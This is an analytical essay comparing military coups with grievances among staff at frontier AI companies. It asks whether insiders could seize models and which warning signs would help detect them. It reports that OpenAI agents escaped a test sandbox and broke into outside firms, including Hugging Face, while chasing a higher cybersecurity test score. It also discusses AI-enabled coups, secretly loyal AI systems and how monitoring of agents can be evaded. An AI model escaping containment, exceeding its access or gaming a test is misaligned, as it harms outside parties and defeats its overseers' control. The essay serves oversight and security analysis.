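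Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising OpenAI, although he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements in May, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares and released most former employees from the ban on criticism.

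In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter calling for the right to warn about risks. Six of them stayed anonymous, The Hill reported. The signatories asked companies not to enforce agreements that bar criticism about risk and to support a culture of open criticism. OpenAI had already made its main concession on exit agreements, so the letter can't have caused it. Press coverage and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign are more likely explanations.

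Resignations may also leave the remaining staff more content on average, because the people who leave an AI company are often the most dissatisfied. In Portugal's captains' movement, by contrast, the few officers who left were already satisfied. Many people who leave AI companies still build frontier models elsewhere. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic within weeks.

### Anthropic's pledge and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

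Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026, partly because a pause by one company could let less careful rivals take the lead. The change drew outside criticism, but Anthropic's staff do not appear to have organised a public protest. It is unclear whether they agreed with the change, objected privately or thought a protest would fail.

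Five months later, many of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter on a closely related problem. In the letter, published on 28 July 2026, employees of several companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control. But they didn't ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

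A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents had been trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

On the day of publication, akrolsmir saved a copy of the list of signers, which had 1,134 entries (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By early August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

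The signers included Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter, and the blogger Zvi reproduces their statements in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many employees had a grievance against their employer, because a junior researcher who signed was publicly agreeing with the boss, and both were asking someone else to act.

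Still, 267 of the 1,134 signers, or 24 per cent, were anonymous. Some may have worried about how their managers would react, particularly if they signed before their company had endorsed the letter. Others may have wanted to avoid publicity.

It is too early to say whether the letter worked, since the tools it called for would take years to build. Executives have not always pushed in the same direction. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast that often covers AI risk, reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could halt the training of a model only by proving an imminent risk to a court in Washington. A halt would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin thinks these conditions would make this power very hard to use. If he is right, Anthropic's leaders supported pacing in principle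 while proposing strict limits on one way to enforce it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, signed "Pacing the Frontier" under his own name and resigned six weeks later, on 8 September 2026. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and complained that the two companies and their competitors were not acting responsibly. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives expressed this fear more openly in private than to the press.

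Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his company shares would have vested. Leaving then makes his stated motive more believable, but people can make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, so it doesn't show that his forecast is accurate.

Two researchers still at Anthropic publicly backed parts of his account. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. Fortune (2026) reported that he put the risk of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Staff could evidently contradict a reassuring picture of their company without resigning first.

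Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei and then Altman promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies. The attention to Coxon's post, which had more than 115 million views, may have helped. But the Hugging Face break-in had already given both companies a reason to act, and executives could not have prepared such a policy from scratch in four days. We also can't tell what either company would have done if he had stayed.

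### Three dismissals at OpenAI

About three weeks later, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside research organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, but it has not published the details. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. Korbak says his managers told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he believes he was actually fired for warning that OpenAI was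 losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

The company's reason and the one Korbak says he heard could refer to the same conduct. OpenAI might regard something he told METR as a breach of its information rules without objecting to its work with METR. Outsiders don't know what he sent, so they can't judge whether the breach was serious or an excuse to remove a critic.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter dated October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave the company's oversight bodies their own version of events. They denied leaking a story to the press about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with outsiders. Wang said OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting and had failed to remove that access when she asked. She said she had opened a sensitive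 message by accident and reported it within minutes.

They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, avoid making its models harder to monitor, and set clear rules on what staff may tell outside safety organisations. They also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had not fired anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement, in which the company also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed that the whole industry needed to keep its models monitorable. It did not reinstate the three researchers or disclose its evidence.

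Even if the dismissals began as an ordinary dispute over confidentiality, they may have created a new grievance, as punishing mutineers can. OpenAI had already fired two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he had only shared a document on safety with outside experts. Staff who see such cases without the evidence have to guess which conversations could get them fired.

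Some AI staff are still talking. In November, more than two dozen sources told the news site Axios about disagreements between researchers and executives at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*. Some researchers had called for a pause in training more powerful models. The sources were anonymous, which fits the claim that people are afraid to speak openly, but anonymous sources are common in reporting on all kinds of companies.

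### Google and Project Maven

Staff have also objected to what governments do with their work. In 2017 Google began helping the US defence department to analyse drone footage with AI, under Project Maven. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google should not be in the business of war. About 4,000 eventually signed, and roughly a dozen employees resigned.

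In June Google's managers told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Pichai also published principles that ruled out work on weapons. Google had expected much larger government contracts to follow, so this was a real concession, most likely prompted by the staff's campaign.

The concession was limited, since Google let the existing contract run to its end and the department continued the work with other suppliers. In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons work from its principles. This was a commitment problem, because employees couldn't enforce the promise once the protest was over.

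Bloomberg reported in 2018 that nine Google engineers had refused to build a security feature the company needed for sensitive government work. This went further than signing a letter because they withheld their labour, but they did not interfere with any existing system.

### Anthropic and the defence department

The 2026 dispute over military use began with executives. Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The department wanted these limits removed.

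In late February, Google and OpenAI employees published "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signers on 27 February. The next day there were 666, 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. The signers thought the department was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in, and they wanted to show one another that they opposed the demands.

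More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on its Gemini models, according to The Decoder. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reports that worker groups also urged Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the department's terms, and linked the issue to contracts with immigration agencies.

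Despite the letter, OpenAI's executives reached their own deal with the department hours after the department's talks with Anthropic collapsed, apparently on terms that Anthropic had rejected. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", and Altman suggested it was bad for society when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

OpenAI's staff were much less united than in 2023. More than nine in ten threatened to leave that year, but only 93 had signed the military letter by 28 February, when the company had grown to several thousand people. The signers also had less leverage, because they only asked their leaders to refuse, whereas the staff in 2023 had threatened to leave for a named employer.

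On 3 March the department barred Anthropic's products from its supply chain under two laws. Anthropic sued, and employees of rival companies filed a supporting brief, which they signed in a personal capacity.

The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California ruled that one of the two designations was invalid and had unlawfully punished Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges accepted that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic's model might refuse to cooperate during an operation, even if the company meant no harm. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18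 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

The staff who signed the February letter claimed that the department had considered using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. This 1950 law lets the president require companies to give priority to government orders. According to Mr Branding, the signers also claimed that the department had discussed measures to make Anthropic provide its models for military use. They were not party to the talks, so the letter is weak evidence of what the department intended. It does show that several hundred AI employees took the possibility seriously enough to sign.

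The department excluded Anthropic from government work instead of taking control of it. This harmed the whole company, which makes the grievance corporate in the sense used for armies. Anthropic's leaders fought the exclusion in court, and many of the employees who protested worked for companies the government had not punished.

### Proposals to nationalize AI developers

By December 2026 the US government had not nationalized a frontier AI developer. The idea had moved closer to mainstream politics, though most proposals were for partial government ownership. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that in June President Trump spoke of making the public a partner in the AI revolution, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders both showed interest in partial government ownership. On 30 October the journalist Ackerman called for full nationalization in *We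 Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), arguing that such a dangerous technology should not belong to a few rich men.

Partial government ownership would change little about staff's work if the government held only a few non-voting shares, but a government that appointed directors could decide which models the company trained and who could use them.

The government can also exert considerable control without owning anything. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access to it into restricted tiers.

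Staff have organised no known protest against nationalization. They may think it unlikely, or some may welcome it. Two months after OpenAI fired him, Aschenbrenner published an essay predicting that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by about 2027 or 2028, and arguing that this would be safer than leaving it to start-ups. Less than eight weeks after Trump's remarks, the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" also asked for more government involvement, but they did not mention ownership.

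In February, at least 93 OpenAI employees asked their company to refuse the government's military demands. In July, more than 300 asked the government to help slow AI down. We don't know how many signed both letters, but the two requests are consistent, because staff can object to one use of state power while supporting another.

### Pay and working conditions

Pay was a common complaint in armies, but it is largely absent from public protests at frontier AI developers, which pay their researchers very well. The nearest example comes from Microsoft, a much larger and more varied employer. The Free Press Journal's *'Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising'* reports that in November 2026 current and former employees were circulating a letter that called work there joyless and blamed heavy workloads, repeated reorganisations and pressure to use AI tools.

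Microsoft had just offered buyouts to about 60,000 people. Some staff had received pay rises below 1 per cent in a year when the company was spending more than $100 billion on AI. The letter also covered contracts with the US immigration authorities and the Israeli military, so even this protest was only partly about the employees' own conditions.

### Has anyone seized a model?

None of these disputes led staff to take control of a model, copy one without permission in protest, or shut down a company's systems. AI agents carried out the Hugging Face break-in, and nobody has shown that an employee directed them. OpenAI accused the three people it fired of mishandling information, not of interfering with its models.

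Employees have taken other valuable material for different reasons. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. He seems to have wanted money and a career, not to correct a wrong at Google. His case shows that an insider can take secrets from a large AI company and go unnoticed by managers for months.

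A company might also keep quiet about sabotage or theft, especially if the attempt failed, so such cases could be missing from the public record, as many coup plots are.

The number of known disputes is also small. Staff or former staff acted in nine of the episodes in the table below. Even if one in ten such episodes led to a seizure, the chance of seeing none in nine would be about 39 per cent (0.9⁹ = 0.39).

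| Episode | Complaint | What staff did | What executives did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | The board had removed the chief executive | More than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave | Altman negotiated his return; Microsoft offered jobs | Altman returned and most of the directors who removed him left the board |
| OpenAI, 2024–25 | The nonprofit would lose control | Twelve former employees filed a brief; about ten signed a letter | Proposed the plan, then revised it | The nonprofit kept control, after talks with two attorneys general |
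| OpenAI, 2024 | Neglect of safety and limits on criticism | Several resigned; 13 people from three companies signed a letter | Dissolved a safety team | OpenAI dropped its most restrictive exit terms before the letter |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The company had dropped its pledge to pause | No known collective protest | Changed the policy | The pledge was gone |
| Several companies, July 2026 | The world lacks tools to slow AI development | 1,134 signed at launch, including executives | Several signed; Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter | No clear effect yet |
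| Anthropic, September 2026 | AI companies were racing irresponsibly | One resigned and two colleagues backed him | Amodei and Altman promised to embed evaluators | The promises followed within days, but the link is uncertain |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Dismissals could silence safety staff | Three dismissed employees published a letter | Defended the dismissals | OpenAI repeated its promise on outside assessors |
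| Google, 2018 | Military use of AI | About 4,000 signed a letter and about a dozen resigned | Decided not to renew the contract | Google banned weapons work until 2025 |
| Google and OpenAI, February–March 2026 | Military demands on AI companies | Nearly 900 signed a letter; some supported Anthropic in court | Anthropic refused the demands; OpenAI made a deal | The department barred Anthropic's products; the case continues |
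| Several companies, 2026 | Proposals for government ownership | No known collective protest | No joint response known | No nationalization by December |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Workload, AI mandates and government contracts | An unknown number circulated a letter | Offered buyouts before the letter drew wide attention | No known concession |

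## How far does the comparison between officers and AI staff hold?

Armies sometimes seize power after a government harms them, and AI staff also complain when someone threatens their company or its purpose. To conclude that aggrieved AI staff might seize control of what they build, we need four further claims:

1. AI insiders, meaning people whose jobs give them access to a frontier developer's models, computing systems or key decisions, control something decisive.
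2. They share an institutional identity, so they treat a threat to the institution as a threat to themselves.
3. Such a threat can make a seizure more attractive to them than the alternatives.
4. Enough of them could act together to succeed.

The comparison fails for ordinary AI staff mainly because they have better alternatives than officers do. It is harder to dismiss for the few people with privileged access, though ambition could motivate them as easily as grievance. Automation is probably making these people more important.

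### What would count as a seizure?

An insider seizure is an attempt by AI insiders to take control of a frontier model, or of the computing systems it runs on, without legal authority. This adapts Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup attempt, which counts only open attempts. The one change is that secret attempts also count, because a company might not notice for months that an employee had copied a model or trained it to obey someone else.

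A company keeps control of its models when staff resign, sign a letter, go on strike or refuse to build something, so none of these acts is a seizure. The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 was lawful, so it was not a seizure either. An employee who deletes a model commits sabotage, but nobody gains control of anything. Linwei Ding committed theft when he copied Google's chip secrets.

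Strikers who lock executives out of the company's systems until it meets their demands would be harder to classify. They resemble the mutineers who held the city of Bouaké in Côte d'Ivoire to get their bonuses and didn't want to govern. But Bouaké was not the seat of government, whereas these strikers would be holding the systems that a seizure aims to control. Their action therefore counts as a seizure, even if they plan to give the systems back.

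Which party corresponds to the government depends on the dispute. If staff object to a company's strategy, they are opposing the executives, who run it day to day. If they object to a restructuring, the board may have the final say. If the state tries to nationalize the company, staff and executives may be on the same side.

Executives can also seize control themselves by using a model for purposes the board or the law forbids. This is closer to President Fujimori's "self-coup" in Peru, which Powell and Thyne's definition excludes. An analysis of AI companies should include such cases, because executives have more access than almost anyone else.

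### Do AI insiders control anything decisive?

Soldiers who take a capital have often defeated the only people who could stop them. Someone who takes control of a model still has to deal with the police, and running the model at scale requires many chips and a lot of electricity, which the data centre's owner can cut off. Several companies also have models of similar ability, so the other companies could help the authorities respond.

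Insiders may nevertheless have access to more powerful models than outsiders do. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Peter Wildeford's observation that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than those they sell. How much this matters depends on a company's lead over its rivals and whether they can catch up.

METR used internal data and staff interviews to study the pace of progress at one AI developer, Anthropic. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, and thezvi reports a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It is also hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration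 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Faster progress doesn't by itself make one company's model decisive. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it doubles its pace for a year and the rival doesn't, its lead grows to fifteen months of progress at the old pace. If both double their pace, the lead is still three months of progress at the old pace, but the rival can cover it in six weeks. Control of a model would become more like control of an army if one developer sped up much more than the rest.

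### An institution that staff can leave

Officers usually join young, train together and spend their careers in one army. Many AI staff also have a strong sense of shared purpose, but it doesn't tie them to one employer. Dissatisfied officers can't lawfully start a rival army, but dissatisfied OpenAI staff can join a competitor, as Jan Leike did, or found one, as Dario Amodei did.

The open letters of 2026 also drew signers from several companies. This suggests that many staff identify with a profession or a cause at least as much as with a company. If so, a threat to one company may matter less to them than a threat to an army matters to its officers, because the cause can survive at another company. A threat to the cause could anger staff at every company, but they would have no single employer to seize.

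The ability to leave also changes the payoff rule used for officers. In the original example, a budget cut lowered the value of the status quo from 100 to 60, which lowered the chance of success officers needed to attempt a coup from 0.75 to 0.55. If an AI researcher suffers an equally bad setback but can get a job worth 90 to her at a rival, her best alternative falls only to 90, and the chance of success she needs to act falls only to 0.70.

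Even that probably exaggerates the appeal of a seizure. A military government can restore the army's budget, but an engineer who takes a model can't restore her company's mission. She would have a model she couldn't sell openly, and the police would be looking for her. If success is worth less than 90 to her, she is better off taking the other job, even if she is certain to succeed.

Many staff also own shares, which a seizure could make worthless. Anthropic, for instance, was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR studied it, according to ETV Bharat. Shares can also make resigning expensive, so an aggrieved employee who owns many may keep quiet.

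An employee who believes that AI may soon kill everyone is in a different position, because a job at a rival doesn't reduce the danger. Suppose he puts humanity's chance of survival at 60 per cent and counts each percentage point as 1, so that doing nothing is worth 60. Taking his company's model would raise the chance only to 62 per cent, because other companies would carry on. If he failed, the chance would stay at 60 per cent and he would go to prison, which he counts as a loss of 10, so failure is worth 50. For the attempt to be worth as much as doing nothing, he would need a (60 − 50)/(62 − 50) = 0.83 chance of success. If his company were so far ahead that stopping it would raise humanity's chance to 80 per cent, he would need only 0.33.

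The comparison with officers is most worrying in this case, which depends on the company having a large lead. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that a failed attempt might discredit everyone who shared his fear, which would make failure worse than prison alone. It also leaves out the option of warning the public, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic. If he thinks a warning would do some good, he has a better alternative to a seizure than doing nothing.

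Many of the staff who protest also object to a few people holding so much power, so seizing that power themselves would contradict their complaint. This is some protection, but coup-makers have justified taking power despite similar scruples. The Ceylon plotters of 1962 intended to install an interim government, and the Portuguese captains overthrew a dictatorship to democratise the country. Employees could likewise tell themselves that they were only holding a model until someone responsible could take it over.

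### Could enough of them act together?

A colonel who joins a coup can order his battalion to come with him. The manager of a research team cannot do the same with her staff, who can refuse an unlawful instruction and go home. OpenAI's employees acted together within days in 2023, but they acted in public, broke no law and had the support of senior executives, none of which would be true of an attempted seizure of power.

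Small groups keep secrets more easily. If each recruit has a 5 per cent chance of betraying the plot, as assumed earlier for officers, a plot that needs fifty recruits has about an 8 per cent chance of staying secret, and one that needs five has a 77 per cent chance. As AI systems take over more of the work, a seizure of power may require fewer people, which would make it easier to keep secret.

### AI-enabled coups

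Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country. They note that coup leaders have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, so each of these people can help stop a coup by refusing. AI systems that could do these jobs would remove that obstacle.

They describe three ways this could happen. In one, a head of state or military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. He needs someone to supply the systems and set them up to obey him, but he doesn't need a conspiracy inside an AI company. Company staff could refuse to help if they knew what he intended.

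The leaders of an AI project might also give its systems a secret loyalty. A military robot might pass its security tests and later help carry out a coup. This route depends on insiders more than the others do, since someone has to influence how the systems are trained without colleagues finding out.

Finally, senior people in a company could gain exclusive access to AI that is much better than people at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or designing weapons, or the company could give that access to senior government officials. Either group could use the AI to build up its power until it could stage a coup.

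*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own models before releasing them, describes a similar scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model. Without proper oversight, some of them eventually start using it to pursue personal goals and gather power.

Nobody has carried out a coup in any of the ways these scenarios describe. The scenarios also assume AI that can replace large numbers of officials or soldiers, or plan better than the people who would try to stop it. They are useful for showing who would matter if such AI existed. In most of them, that is a political leader, an executive or a small trusted circle, and the rest of the staff matter mainly because they might refuse to help.

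Grievance plays little part in the three routes, which explain how someone could seize power, because ambition is enough of a motive for each. In the payoff rule, ambition raises the value of success and exclusive access raises the chance of it. An executive with a high enough chance of success might act without any grievance, just as an army sure enough of success would rebel without a budget cut.

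*AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a scenario in which the access also comes before the wish to misuse it. Finer noticed something similar in armies, where discovering that nobody can stop them may help put officers in the mood to intervene. If that happens in AI companies, looking for angry staff would miss people who were content until they found out what they could do.

Grievance could still affect the timing. An executive who learned that the board was about to dismiss him, or that the state was about to take over the company, would know he was going to lose his access. He would have the same reason to hurry as General von Lüttwitz, who marched on Berlin in 1920 after the government ordered his best troops to disband. But the danger would come from his combination of access and ambition, and without the grievance he might only have acted later.

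### Does automation weaken staff refusal?

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on the share of its research that AI now does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track how much of AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude, Anthropic's model, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude either leads or does large parts under close direction in more than 90 per cent of the work. It does not yet work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

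These are the company's own figures. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for producing them and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls them the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figures don't measure how well the company would cope if its staff refused to work.

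AI's share of a company's research might matter because the larger it is, the less output the company loses when staff walk out. If people do all the research and half of them leave, the company loses half its output. If AI does 26 per cent of the research, the same walkout reduces output by 37 per cent, and if AI does 80 per cent, by only 10 per cent. This assumes that the remaining staff can supervise all of the AI's work as well as doing their own, which is doubtful today because Claude needs supervision even on the tasks it leads.

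Some staff may become harder to replace as a result. The Decoder reported that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, so a few reviewers who refused to work could in principle hold up thousands of AI agents. But executives in a hurry could skip the review, in which case the refusal would remove a safeguard without slowing the research.

Safety staff have a similar problem. According to Raj, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its research computing power for safety work in a sample week in July, or about 12 per cent if we count only research driven by AI. Computing power is an imperfect measure of effort, as the company cautions. Still, if safety staff went on strike, much of the other research could probably continue for a while, though with less protection.

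The researchers whose refusal would hurt most are those who do what AI can't. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. So some researchers still have considerable leverage, but outsiders can't easily tell how many or for how long. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to thezvi, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, which might have shown which people the company can't do without. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that explaining the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

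According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers it possible that a company of 100 people will do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Suppose 5 per cent of researchers would refuse to help an executive misuse a model, or would report him. In a workforce of 10,000 that is 500 people, and he could hardly keep them all away from the project, but in a workforce of 100 it is only five, and he might avoid hiring them at all.

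Also, fewer people would see what was going on. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. By Raj's figures, about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

No army monitors its officers nearly this closely, and such monitoring could expose an ordinary employee who tried to misuse the agents. It would be less useful against whoever controls the monitor or decides what counts as authorised work.

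AI systems that refused to help with a seizure of power might take over some of the staff's role as a check. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers set and enforce rules against such misuse and have their systems audited for secret loyalties. But unlike a researcher who refuses, an AI system can be retrained, so the people who train it may be able to remove its rules.

Anthropic has promised to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, so they could report what a smaller staff no longer sees. What they can share may be limited, though. In its separate study, METR was free to share its broad conclusions about risk, but not much of the evidence for them.

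Automation could help aggrieved staff seize a model, and it could also help executives misuse one. Five engineers with thousands of agents could do work that once took a large department. But executives can usually grant and revoke access to the best models, so they are likely to gain more from automation than their staff.

Staff who expect to lose their leverage also have a reason to use it soon. Executives may make promises about safety or military use while they need their researchers, and break them once they don't. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, soldiers face the same commitment problem with a government that is going to disband them. The researchers' most obvious response is to demand commitments now, in a form that a court or regulator can enforce later. Unlike the soldiers, they can also leave for a rival for now, but that option will be worth less if every developer automates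 its research at the same time.

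## Could staff grievances serve as warning signs in an AI company?

A grievance alone would be a poor warning sign, because many staff have one and hardly any of them will try to seize a model. Looking for people who bypass the controls on a model would be more useful, whether or not they have complained. There are no known seizures to study, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of employees who damaged their employers' computer systems. Most of these employees had grievances, but the studies start from known offenders, just as histories of coups start from known coups, so they can't show how many aggrieved employees do no harm.

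### What computer saboteurs had in common

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases of computer sabotage in the United States between 1996 and 2002. The researchers, from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, found the cases in Secret Service investigations, court records and the press. In each case, a current or former employee or contractor mainly intended to do harm, so the study leaves out people who stole for money.

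A particular event or series of events set off 92 per cent of the attacks. The most common was losing a job (47 per cent), followed by a dispute with an employer (20 per cent) and a demotion or transfer (13 per cent). Before the attack, 85 per cent of the saboteurs had a grievance, and for 92 per cent of those (about 78 per cent of all the saboteurs) it was about work. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 per cent of cases.

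One saboteur was a system administrator at a defence manufacturer who resented his shrinking role. He moved the software that ran the company's production onto a single server and intimidated a colleague into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company dismissed him for abusing his colleagues, a program he had planted deleted the software. The company estimated the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

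The main triggers for sabotage were personal setbacks, and dissatisfaction with company policy was a motive in only 12 per cent of cases. AI staff who sign open letters object mostly to policy. A researcher who opposes a military contract isn't necessarily dangerous, even if a demoted administrator is. Most saboteurs also deleted or altered data, whereas someone who seizes a model wants to keep it working.

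The study also has no comparison group. Keeney and colleagues traced each case backwards from the harm, and did not look at employees who had similar setbacks but did no harm. The 78 per cent figure would be striking if one in ten other employees had a work grievance, but mean very little if seven in ten did.

In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in a CIA journal, Shaw and Sellers (2015) review cases of spying, sabotage and workplace violence and describe how an employee might come to do harm. On their account, the person starts with some vulnerability, such as a personality problem or a history of breaking rules. Stress at work or at home makes it worse, and the person starts to behave in ways that worry colleagues. The employer then ignores the problem or handles it badly. Few employees meet all four conditions, and good management can still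 help those who do.

Their clearest example of a bad response is the case of a chief information officer whose company fired him for spying on executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company, and after investigators caught him he blamed the rude and humiliating way its security staff had treated him. He may have been sincere, but this explanation also made him look better.

Shaw and Sellers cite an analysis in which 92 per cent of spies had at least one bad experience at work before they handed over secrets. But the analysis counted even a poor performance review or a stressful workplace, and most employees have probably experienced one or the other. Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established".

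### Recent work on AI developers

Few cases of insider harm at AI developers are public. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites an incident at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, as evidence that even junior employees could seriously threaten AI models, but notes that little is known about the incident. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which is about guarding against AI systems that act as hostile insiders, warns that many established methods for managing human insiders have little empirical support.

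*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) advises companies on how to report the risks of models that their own staff use, often before release. It lists personal grievances among an insider's possible motives, alongside ideology and working for a foreign state. It recommends that companies report how they vet staff, how often staff break security rules, how managers deal with people whose behaviour causes concern, and how many people can use, retrain or copy each model.

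Delaney and colleagues treat a low number of flagged employees as evidence of safety if vetting is thorough and deterrents are strong. But this number depends on what a company chooses to flag. It may be low because the company isn't looking, or high because the company is flagging its critics. The number of people who can copy a model is harder to misinterpret. Delaney and colleagues also warn that even the best vetting will miss some foreign agents, who may have no grievance.

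### What would a useful sign be?

A useful warning sign has to be much more common among people planning a seizure than among everyone else. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 1,500 have a grievance about work and one is planning to take a model. If the planner has a 78 per cent chance of being aggrieved, the same as the share of saboteurs who were, each aggrieved employee has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being the planner. That is less than three times the 1 in 5,000 chance for any employee, and the company would have 1,500 people to investigate.

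Now suppose the company looks for people who can copy the model and have secretly tried to switch off a log or avoid getting a second person's approval. If five people fit, and there is a 60 per cent chance the planner is one of them, each has a 12 per cent chance of being the planner. At least four of the five are innocent, and may have acted because the log was slowing down their work. But the company can question five people without treating nearly a third of its staff as suspects.

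The company can carry out the second search without knowing who has complained. If it learned that one of the five had a grievance, that person's chance of being the planner would rise from 12 to about 26 per cent. But it should still question all five, because concentrating on the aggrieved might lead it to overlook an ambitious executive with no grievance.

All these figures except the 78 per cent are invented, but the sabotage study gives some reason to look at what people do to a company's systems. In 47 per cent of cases the saboteur took an overt step to prepare, such as stealing backup copies, and in 37 per cent the planning was noticeable. Investigators judged this after the attack, when they knew what to look for, and still found that most of the planning was not noticeable. A company that relied on such signs would therefore miss many attacks.

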